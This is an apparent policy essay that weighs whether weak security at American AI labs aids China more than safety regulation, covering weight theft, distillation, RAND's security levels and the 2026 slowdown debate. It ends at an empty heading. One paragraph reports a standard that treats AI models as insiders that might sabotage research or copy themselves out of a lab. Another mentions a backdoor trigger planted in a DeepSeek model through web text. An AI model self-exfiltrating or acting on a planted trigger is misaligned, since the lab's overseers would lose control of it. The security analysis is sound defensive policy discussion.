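# Does weak security at American AI labs help China more than safety regulation does?

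## What there is to steal from an AI lab, and how protection is measured

American companies train the most capable AI models in the world, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI follow some months behind. The American lead is the number of months between the best models on each side. A common argument in Washington, the restraint argument, is that safety rules would forfeit this lead. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", says the United States is only six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead through overregulation. The restraint argument applies to a voluntary slowdown as much as to a law.

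The reply is that if a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) cannot keep its work from Chinese intelligence services, its progress is partly China's too. Going faster then adds less to the American lead than it seems to. This reply has a weaker and a stronger version, which people often fail to distinguish. The comparative claim is that weak lab security helps China more than safety regulation does. The main-channel claim is that it helps China more than any other channel does, including access to American chips, published research and China's own engineering.

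Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the stronger claim in 2024. In the *lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness, he called failing to protect the labs' technical secrets "probably the most likely way in which China is able to stay competitive", and considered it a much bigger issue than export controls on chips. The blogger Scott Alexander ranks export controls on chips as the most important issue in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from December 2025. He thinks the proposed safety laws cost very little and might even help, by pushing labs to secure their models. His ranking is compatible with the claim that weak security helps China more than safety regulation does.

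An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose theft shortens the American lead by four months, chip smuggling by eight months and safety law by two weeks. The comparative claim is then true, but the main-channel claim is false because smuggling shortens the lead more than theft does. The comparative claim would also be true if theft shortened the lead by three weeks and regulation by one, though the claim would then matter little.

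### What a rival could take

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) lists what there is to steal from an AI lab: the models and the three inputs used to make them, which are algorithms, data and hardware. Helen Toner, who testified in April 2026, is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board.

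A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Most frontier labs keep this file private, but some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and these give an idea of the size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per number. At two bytes each, the file would be 5.6 terabytes. Toner estimates that the leading models are several terabytes, which makes theft "non-trivial but possible".

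The file's size helps the defender somewhat. Copying 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft takes 144 days, which gives the lab time to notice it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives size as one reason why duplication or theft of weights is easier to monitor or prevent.

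According to RAND, a thief who gets the file also needs compute, the processing power of AI chips, and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, but still a substantial amount. Kimi K3, for example, uses only 104 billion of its parameters on any one token (a fragment of a word), but running it at speed requires enough memory for all 2.8 trillion. The thief avoids the need for a research team, months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner says training costs. The thief can also train the model further, or run it without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

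Algorithmic secrets are a lab's unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models: designs, training recipes, practical know-how, new research ideas and the results of failed experiments. Toner points out that such a secret is often a few sentences long, or perhaps just one, which an intruder could copy from an internal document or a messaging platform. Researchers who change jobs also carry secrets between companies and countries. At the upper end, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of algorithmic secrets, mentions complete training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code. Such a pipeline is still perhaps only a few megabytes, around a millionth the size of a weight file, so a cap on outgoing traffic would not stop its theft.

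Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example of a valuable insight that is hard to defend is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Someone who steals a training method still needs compute, data and engineers good enough to carry it out. A criminal gang could do little with the method except sell it, whereas an established Chinese developer could use it. Unlike a stolen model, a stolen method can also improve the models the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have had no model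 to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Some methods give an advantage for years, and others for only a few weeks before competitors discover them or something better replaces them.

Stolen weights mostly give the thief one good model now, which becomes outdated as newer models come out, while stolen secrets improve the thief's chances of building the next one. The two overlap a little, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

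Toner's list of training data includes text collections of several trillion words, much of it from the open internet, as well as examples that experts have written by hand, rankings of competing answers, and text generated by other AI models. At around six bytes per English word, a trillion words of plain text take up about six terabytes, so the big collections are at least as large as the weights. The hand-made material is much smaller and harder to replace. A thief with the data still needs compute, methods and staff to train a model on it. RAND observes that labs often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can collect some of it legally and might steal some of the rest from a supplier.

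The last target is hardware, specifically chip designs. These are engineering documents and layout files. Chip companies such as Nvidia hold many of them, although Google also designs its own AI chips. A thief needs more help to use chip designs than any of the other three targets. Toner considers stolen designs of limited use without leading-edge chip factories, the overwhelming majority of which are operated by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The other three targets also require hardware, since a thief needs chips to run stolen weights and many more to exploit stolen methods or data.

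### Distillation

Chinese developers can also benefit from American models without breaking in, through distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and labs now routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported detecting on their services in early 2026. A developer opens accounts with an American lab, sends the model a great many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This gives the developer training data but not the teacher's weights, because the service sends back only the model's output. The student's own weights still have to be trained. Toner therefore describes distillation as a way to accelerate or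 skip certain phases of development, but insufficient to steal a model. Hardening a lab, meaning raising the protection of its weights and secrets towards what would stop a state, does little against a distiller who comes in as a paying customer. The lab has to spot the suspicious accounts, and may turn away honest customers when it guesses wrong. Because the defence is different, it makes sense to count distillation separately from weak security.

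### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attack that a system at that level should stop. The last column of the table below gives one example of what each level adds to the one before.

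| Level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's resources, roughly | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
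| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Limits in hardware on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

From SL4 to SL5, the attacker's staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, uses the same top attacker. It describes about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who have years to spend on the operation and a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades.

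A state attacker, meaning an intelligence service or a group working for one, can therefore operate at either of two levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones. Whether SL4 would be enough against China depends on how badly Beijing wants what a particular lab has and how many times it tries. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40 per cent.

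RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most attacks of its class, but only that one could plausibly claim the same of a system at SL5. It presents its lists of measures as benchmarks rather than a complete standard or a compliance regime, so placing a lab on the scale takes judgement. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent protection against hacking does not stop someone from walking out with a drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic secrets, with extra measures, and think a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets.

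An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse it, for example a researcher who copies files for a rival. An insider has much less money and technical skill than a hacking group, but also needs less of both. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

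The SL3 label fits a disgruntled employee acting alone, but a researcher whom a foreign service has bribed, blackmailed or planted belongs higher on the scale, because that person has a state's resources behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect planted staff to remain hard to detect even at level 4, where the main protection is to divide up the secrets so that no one person can reach them all. The experts they consulted were most concerned about intelligence gathered through people, including employees who reveal information unintentionally in a conference talk or a casual conversation.

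Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models as potential insiders. A model working inside a lab might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab, either because training gave it the wrong goals or because an attacker tampered with it. They expect defences against such a model to overlap substantially with defences against a state, and they leave measures specific to models for later versions of the standard.

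## The case that safety regulation is the bigger help to China

In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI to first place on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by blind tests of their coding. David Sacks, who still advises the White House on technology, blamed American policy. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his complaint that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with fines proportional to a company's global revenue. Sacks prefers what he calls permissionless innovation, with "targeted" measures against particular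 risks.

Politicians and companies had been arguing for some time that restraint would help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes many of them and disagrees. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A House Republican told another hearing that year that "we're in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned that America would lose to China without it, but Congress rejected the proposal.

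### The slowdown debate of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. This was a considerable change from 2023, when he told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators with internal access and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down. In July, 1,134 lab employees had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

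President Trump refused, saying that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), carried by ABC7 San Francisco. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but thought that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips in question and so gains from a fast build-out, also wanted the country to move "as fast as we can", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products.

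Sacks, by contrast, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline the labs. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the alarm about AI that "this is becoming a panic".

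This is hard to reconcile with his warnings about the lead. A month's delay shortens the lead equally whether Anthropic and OpenAI choose it or a regulator imposes it. Perhaps Sacks was calling their bluff. More charitably, he may care about who can reverse the decision. A company can end its own slowdown within days if a Chinese rival gets close, whereas repealing a law or closing an agency may take years. On that reading, the restraint argument is mainly about rules that outlast the reasons for them, which seems to be its best form.

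### How a rule could cost the lead

The argument starts from America's short lead over China. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is in line with DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), which described China in July as "lagging by just a few months", after being up to five years behind. A one-month delay would use up about 4 per cent of a two-year lead, but about 14 per cent of a seven-month one.

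Safety rules can delay releases directly, for example by making a lab wait for a test. If the lab keeps working on its next model during a fixed one-month wait, every release comes a month later, but the American lead in released models shrinks by a month only once. The loss compounds only if the wait also slows work on the next model, perhaps because the lab needs customers' revenue or feedback, or because the rule stops its own researchers from using the new model.

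Legal risk may slow a lab further. A company that is unsure how a regulator will interpret a rule, and could be fined a share of its worldwide revenue, might hold back a model that the rule allows. The number of proposed rules adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related state bills by March 2025 and argued that burdensome compliance could undermine national security.

These delays would not affect the American lead if China accepted the same ones. Sacks expects that it will not, and American regulators cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights. Customers who tire of waiting for an American model may therefore move to a Chinese one with fewer safeguards. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology gives some reason to worry about this in *Dark models* (2026), citing a Taiwanese security firm that saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their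 attacks after handing part of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. The firm's chief analyst said DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails". If American rules push users towards such models, the rules could make the world less safe as well as shorten the lead.

China does regulate AI, however. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before public deployment, and Abiri reports that regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they completed its assessment. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. The law professor Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, calls the Chinese rules "strategically lenient". The restraint argument therefore needs only the claim that Beijing would not slow its developers in step with an American slowdown. That is plausible, since Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an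 AI slowdown*, judges global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, hopes that Chinese developers will reach the same conclusions and agree to a mutual slowdown.

Finally, the lead has to be hard to regain once lost. Abiri lists the usual reasons to think it is: the leader can raise the billions of dollars that new data centres cost, export controls keep the best chips from its rivals, and customers who have built their business on one company's models find it expensive to switch. The switching costs could help China if its models became the standard abroad during an American delay. But the United States would still have its money and chips afterwards, which would help it catch up.

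### Krishnan's reply to Alexander

Scott Alexander thinks safety laws would cost very little, based on an estimate that they would add only 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. In a reply on Strange Loop Canon, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's premises, including America's roughly tenfold advantage in compute and the importance of export controls. But he thinks the direct cost of a rule is the wrong thing to count.

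Krishnan compares testing at AI labs to Facebook's legal department, which has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent. He thinks the strain on the business is far greater than that share suggests, because everyone else has to wait for the lawyers, answer them and work around them. Testing would similarly take up researchers' time as well as evaluators'. He also suspects that more compliance would put off the ambitious 22-year-olds whom labs want to hire. The Facebook example makes the slowdown plausible, but Krishnan does not measure it, and he accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to be worth it. On hiring, a reader replied below the essay that the strong researchers they knew mostly wanted to build advanced AI with some care, and that many had chosen Anthropic.

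Krishnan's second worry is a regulatory ratchet, in which a sensible first rule creates an apparatus that then expands. He points to financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. If he is right, the drawbacks of a small safety law include the chance that it leads to larger ones.

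Another concern is vague rules. Krishnan asks what red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) is supposed to achieve, and how anyone would measure bias. Unless a rule is specific and its benefit directly visible, he fears an "invisible graveyard", a phrase that critics of the FDA use for patients who died waiting for a drug. For AI, the equivalent would be useful products that nobody built, which can't be counted. His examples of state laws weaken the point somewhat. Colorado's law is about discrimination by algorithms, Washington's is about deepfakes, and Utah's is about chatbots disclosing that they are AI. A lab may have to comply with all of them, but they are little evidence of the cost Alexander had estimated, that of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

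Krishnan also doubts that security is the problem. Model weights are worth billions of dollars, he writes, "and are protected accordingly". He would welcome stronger protection, but thinks it would help against China only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on theft, which he says it "definitely does not seem" to at the moment. The value of the weights is weak evidence that they are well protected, because a lab whose weights are copied can still sell access to them, so its own loss may be much smaller than the loss to the American lead. The lab has good commercial reasons to stop criminals and competitors, but weaker ones to pay for protection against a top-priority operation by a state.

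His conclusion is milder than the restraint argument. He finds it "by no means assured" that safety rules would make America lose the race, or that they would not. He does not think most current proposals would yet turn the country into "the Brussels of AI", and he wants each rule judged separately.

### What this side can say about theft

Supporters of the restraint argument can accept that China steals from the labs and still oppose safety regulation. Even if theft shortens the American lead by far more than a safety law would, the law would shorten it further, and it would not reduce the loss from theft unless it also improved security. Weak security could therefore help China more than regulation does, and the law could still be a bad idea for anyone who cares only about the lead.

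Proponents of this view can also argue that theft is a crime, to be answered with counter-intelligence, prosecution and better security rather than rules about what a lab may release. Policing has limits against a foreign state, however. Lee says the Justice Department seized the domains of a Chinese hacking platform in August 2026. The contractor group behind it, which worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security, had been operating since May 2018. A seizure can disrupt the next operation but does not get a copied file back. If labs will not pay for better security voluntarily, the government may also have to require it, which would be a form of regulation.

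A further argument is that releasing models quickly protects the leader, because a stolen model becomes outdated when a better one comes out. Suppose a thief copies a model on the day of its release and needs two months to get it running. If the leader releases a clearly better model every four months, the thief has two months with a model as good as the leader's. If safety rules stretch the interval to six months, the thief has four months, twice as long.

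This argument works for a single theft. But a thief with lasting access to the lab can take the next model too, so the leader's speed benefits the thief as well. The argument is also weaker for algorithmic secrets, some of which remain useful over several generations of models.

### Do leads gained by deregulation last?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls giving up oversight to gain speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if the American lead lasts, if rules slow developers down, and if being first adds more security than rushing removes. He rejects all three premises. Against the first, he cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times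 as much AI computing infrastructure as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computation, open publication and researchers who change jobs. He concludes that deregulation brings a temporary benefit but creates permanent risks.

Defenders can question how well the percentages measure the American lead. The gap in scores was closing by about 0.6 percentage points a month, and at that rate it would have disappeared by May 2025. More than a year later, Sacks and others still put China several months behind. China can apparently score almost as well and still be months behind, and American labs can stay ahead for years by replacing each model before China matches it. Because they have to keep renewing this lead, it is arguably more vulnerable to delay than one that would last by itself.

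They can also argue that a short lead might be enough. Abiri concedes that the bargain could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. The usual route to such benefits is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, so that whoever starts first pulls away. Krishnan does not put much weight on this scenario, but says that if it happens "losing is forever", whereas with more ordinary AI, losing means America becomes like Europe.

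Even then, being first may not decide who wins. The same reader of Krishnan's essay pointed out that a rival who starts a few months later but improves faster would overtake the leader, unless the leader had used its head start to buy up the chips or otherwise stop the rival. Abiri also thinks racing is most dangerous in this scenario, because it pushes states to deploy systems they cannot control. And if a few months can decide everything, so can a few months gained by theft. A defender who gives this answer to Abiri therefore has to treat the labs' security as urgent too.

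### Measured costs and political predictions

Some of the burdens of safety regulation can be measured, at least once a specific rule exists. A lab can record evaluators' fees, staff hours and days of waiting, and a pre-release assessment can delay a release by months, as it did with ERNIE Bot. Researchers could look for the wider slowdown Krishnan describes by comparing release schedules before and after a law, though they would have to separate the law's effect from everything else that changed. The size of the American lead can also be measured, though there is some dispute about how.

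The ratchet is a prediction about politics, and the evidence for it is mixed so far. The 781 state bills suggest an appetite for more rules, but they may not become law, and the Associated Press notes that even narrow attempts at AI rules in Congress have failed over the years. Political pressure can also loosen rules. Kimi K3's success immediately gave Sacks an argument for doing so, and Congress might well agree with him if it saw China catch up. It is unclear whether Congress would act in time, or whether Beijing would ever slow down in return for American restraint.

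Abiri reports that the median approval time at the FDA, one of Krishnan's own examples, fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. That counts against the idea that regulation only gets heavier, although the figure leaves out the years of trials before a company applies. Even 9.9 months is longer than the whole lead Sacks thinks America has, which helps explain why the comparison with drug approval alarms people like him.

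## The case that weak security is the bigger help to China

Leopold Aschenbrenner also wants America to stay ahead of China, but the threat he described in 2024 was weak security at the labs. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that if the labs can't keep their weights secure, "we're just building AGI for the CCP". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party. If China could copy the result, the money and talent America puts into AI would do little to keep it ahead.

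He did not think China would gain much from stealing the weights of the models available in 2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, without the methods used to train them. He worried more about algorithmic secrets, because the labs were already working out the methods that much stronger models would use. On this view, secrets leaked in 2024 could help China build a 2027 model.

Aschenbrenner based his estimate of the secrets' value on the trend that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. That compounds to tenfold over two years and a hundredfold over four, which is the range he gave for the value of well-kept secrets. He estimated that American chip controls raised China's compute costs perhaps threefold, so on his figures a single year of leaked methods would cancel their effect. However, the trend includes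 methods that researchers publish and methods that Chinese developers would have found themselves. Only the rest is lost through weak security. Aschenbrenner expected the rest to be large because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances.

He also predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, and that American labs would be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. By late 2026 the American labs were months ahead. A large leak could explain the smaller lead, but it could also be that secrets mattered less than he thought, or that China kept up through distillation and its own research.

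Aschenbrenner considers theft of the weights the greater worry once AI can do AI research. A country that stole such a model could start its own recursive self-improvement, even from far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He thought adequate protection would take years to build. A lab that started late would have to either press ahead and hand the model to China, or wait for the protection and perhaps lose the lead anyway.

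This scenario is closer than it was in 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, concludes that it makes no sense for America to let its labs push the frontier until they are secure against states. Aschenbrenner shares this fear but wants to harden the labs so that America wins the race, with enough of a lead to take, say, an extra six months for safety at the most dangerous point.

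### Ladish on the labs' incentives

Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security team in 2022 and runs the non-profit Palisade Research, gave a similar warning in a talk at the EA Global conference in February 2024. He thought AI companies were not on track to secure their weights, and cited the F-35 fighter as one example of the risk. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property and had strong reasons to protect it. Chinese attackers broke into some of the less secure contractors, used that access to reach others, and took many of the designs. China then built a similar aircraft. Stolen weights would be easier to use than stolen aircraft designs, because running them takes only chips and people with the right skills, rather than factories and years of engineering.

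Ladish's main argument is that commercial incentives might take a lab to SL3, and perhaps SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed might take a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that did not.

He expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial property from the labs. He had no case to point to, but he noted that most of the targets in leaked records of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, never appeared in public reports of hacking. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that the labs are safe, though it isn't evidence of a theft either.

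Ladish is as concerned about safety as about competition. Many plans for handling dangerous AI depend on a cautious developer, and someone desperate enough to steal a model probably won't be very cautious with it. But he also called security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, since engineers already know how to secure most of the parts.

### Agreement across party lines

Scott Alexander, who supports safety laws, argues in Astral Codex Ten that it is unclear even whether they help or hurt America in the AI race. He gives several ways they might help. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights. Supporters of AI safety also want chips that reveal their location, which would make smuggling harder. American rules might strengthen the people in China who favour caution. A small rule now might also prevent an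 accident that would lead to much heavier rules.

Only the part about SB 53 concerns lab security, and a lab can report on its security without improving it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) makes this objection to Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory transparency. Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, but he wants the state to classify the most dangerous models and the methods for building them, audit the data centres that hold them, and vet the staff. Models that pose little risk would stay unregulated. He thinks light-touch policy leaves companies to defend themselves against a foreign state, and that they will fail.

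The view also has supporters on the Trump-aligned right. Mahmood (2026) wrote *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president. Like Ladish, he thinks the labs have too little incentive to invest in security. Congress has told the Department of War to develop a security framework for AI, but Mahmood complains that the framework has no deadline and applies only to direct military contractors. He wants strong federal security standards across the frontier labs. He also cites security staff who say their companies discouraged them from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses.

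Alexander wrote in late 2025 that no other political actor had been as interested in such measures as the safety movement. By April 2026 that claim was harder to defend, because an institute on David Sacks's side of politics was asking for what is in effect AI regulation.

Mahmood adds that an intruder could sabotage American work as well as copy it, for example by deleting saved versions of a model in training or putting subtle faults into the code. Weak security can therefore also shrink America's lead over China by slowing American labs down. But some sabotage does not require a break-in. Mahmood describes a researcher who planted a hidden trigger in a DeepSeek model just by changing text on the open internet, which better security at the lab would not have prevented.

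The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has gone further than any of them. Aschenbrenner quotes him as assuming that all the American labs are "fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research and code every night. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes an essay published by Andreessen's firm as calling Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Anyone who believes both claims should be at least as worried about the labs' security as about any safety bill.

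### The argument in premises

These writers emphasise different parts of the argument. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. China wants what the American labs hold.
2. The labs cannot stop China from taking it.
3. China can use what it takes.
4. Each American advance therefore passes to China quickly.
5. Safety rules shorten the American lead by less than this does.
6. So weak lab security helps China more than safety regulation does.

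The weakest step is from the first three premises to the fourth, because China might want the labs' work, be able to take it and be able to use it, and still not have taken much. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), security reviews put both companies at or just below level three of five, well short of what would stop a state. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Both can be true if China has not tried hard enough or has not been caught.

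How much China wants the labs' work also matters, because an advanced attack is expensive. Ladish thinks that the best state attackers can compromise almost any target, but that each use of an undiscovered software flaw risks exposing it, and a new one can cost millions of dollars. Attackers therefore have to choose their targets. Aschenbrenner took some comfort from this in 2024, when he thought Beijing had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and was not making its greatest efforts. So the first premise depends on China wanting the labs' work more than most other things its spies could pursue.

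There is good evidence that Chinese developers want American capabilities and can use them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This evidence is mostly about distillation, and using stolen weights takes different skills. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that the theft of weights could lose years of technological advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that theft lets a competitor catch up only if the competitor can run and improve the model well enough.

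The fourth premise is also stronger than the conclusion requires. Even if China missed most American advances and got the others late, weak security would still help it more than safety rules do, provided the rules set America back by less than China gained.

### How theft changes the cost of a delay

The losses from theft and regulation depend on each other, though the premises treat them as separate. A simple model shows how. Suppose that China would be *a* months behind if it worked alone, and that it needs *d* months to steal an American model and put it to use. China will use whichever route is quicker, so the American lead is the smaller of *a* and *d*.

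If *a* is 18 months and *d* is 5 months, both invented figures, America's lead is 5 months. If a safety rule then slows American research by one month, China working alone would be only 17 months behind. But the stolen models would also arrive a month later, so the lead would still be 5 months. The rule would reduce the lead only if it slowed research by more than 13 months. Similarly, if American labs gain two months by dropping a safety measure, their lead doesn't grow, because China also gets the better model two months sooner.

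Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They think racing is unlikely to produce a very large lead as long as labs cannot prevent theft by states. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. Parrack adds that a slower pace would give the labs time to improve their security, though they would have to use it for that.

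The result depends on which part of the work a rule delays. Suppose a lab must wait a month for outside tests before releasing a finished model. A thief who copies the model the day it is finished does not have to wait, so the lead in released models falls from 5 months to 4. A testing rule for finished models could therefore help a thief unless the lab protects the model during the tests.

Racing also still has some value in this model. If American research doubles in speed, China stays 5 months behind, but the gap in ability grows because each of those months contains twice as much progress. This is probably the best reason for racing with insecure labs, and it might matter a great deal if a few months of progress can decide a military contest.

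However, racing makes the labs more attractive to steal from, because each advance increases what a single successful break-in would yield. That gives Beijing more reason to prioritize them as targets, and if it assigns more people to the theft, *d* may shrink. Competition also makes it harder for labs to maintain strong security, for the reason Ladish gives. And a stolen model that can do research would speed up China's own work, so *a* would shrink too.

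If the labs became secure, the lead in this example would grow from 5 months to 18, but each month of delay would then shorten it by a full month. Better security therefore strengthens the argument that restraint helps China, although a month would be a smaller share of the longer lead.

In a short forum note, Peter Jordan points out that security changes the incentive to race. Few investors would pay to build a model that anyone could steal, but if nobody could steal models, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. Better security may therefore disappoint people who hope it will calm the race. Aschenbrenner would mind less, because he wants America far enough ahead to use some of its lead time for safety.

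### What the argument proves about regulation

The argument is strongest against people who oppose a month of safety testing because it would shrink America's lead over China, but ignore security failures that could shrink it by several months. Their position is inconsistent, but they could fix it by supporting stronger security while still opposing safety rules. The argument therefore does not show that safety rules have no drawbacks, or even that they are worth having.

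However, tighter security can also slow research, which makes it awkward to support on grounds of speed. The measures Aschenbrenner lists for the most advanced systems would interfere with a researcher's day far more than SB 53 does. They include data centres cut off from outside networks, research staff working in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and approval by several people before anyone runs code. He expects that only the government could make this work, partly because companies cannot threaten leakers with prison.

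Aschenbrenner answers the complaint that security slows research by saying that America would do better to keep 90 per cent of its pace than to lose its whole edge to theft. That comparison assumes that everything would leak. Suppose, very roughly, that the American edge is the speed of research multiplied by the share of results that stay secret. Security measures that slow research by 10 per cent and stop all leaks are then worthwhile if more than 10 per cent of results would otherwise leak. If they stop only half the leaks, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. These thresholds are fairly low, so his argument can hold even if labs would leak only some of their results, as long as the security measures work.

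Some people doubt that security measures can work against China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls security that would stop a superpower implausible, and aims only to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who might leak a model for ideological reasons. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner consulted thought that even after a private company's crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal AGI weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought a government project might reduce the chance to below 10%.

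Suppose theft shortens America's lead over China by four months, but the best security America could realistically build would prevent only one month of that loss. Weak security in the broad sense accounts for all four months, but a policymaker choosing what to do should count only the month that better security could save. In that case, a safety rule that shortened the lead by two months would shorten it by more than stronger security could extend it.

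A law that requires security, as Arnold and Mahmood both want in some form, can also require safety tests, so policymakers do not have to choose between them.

### What the main-channel claim needs in addition

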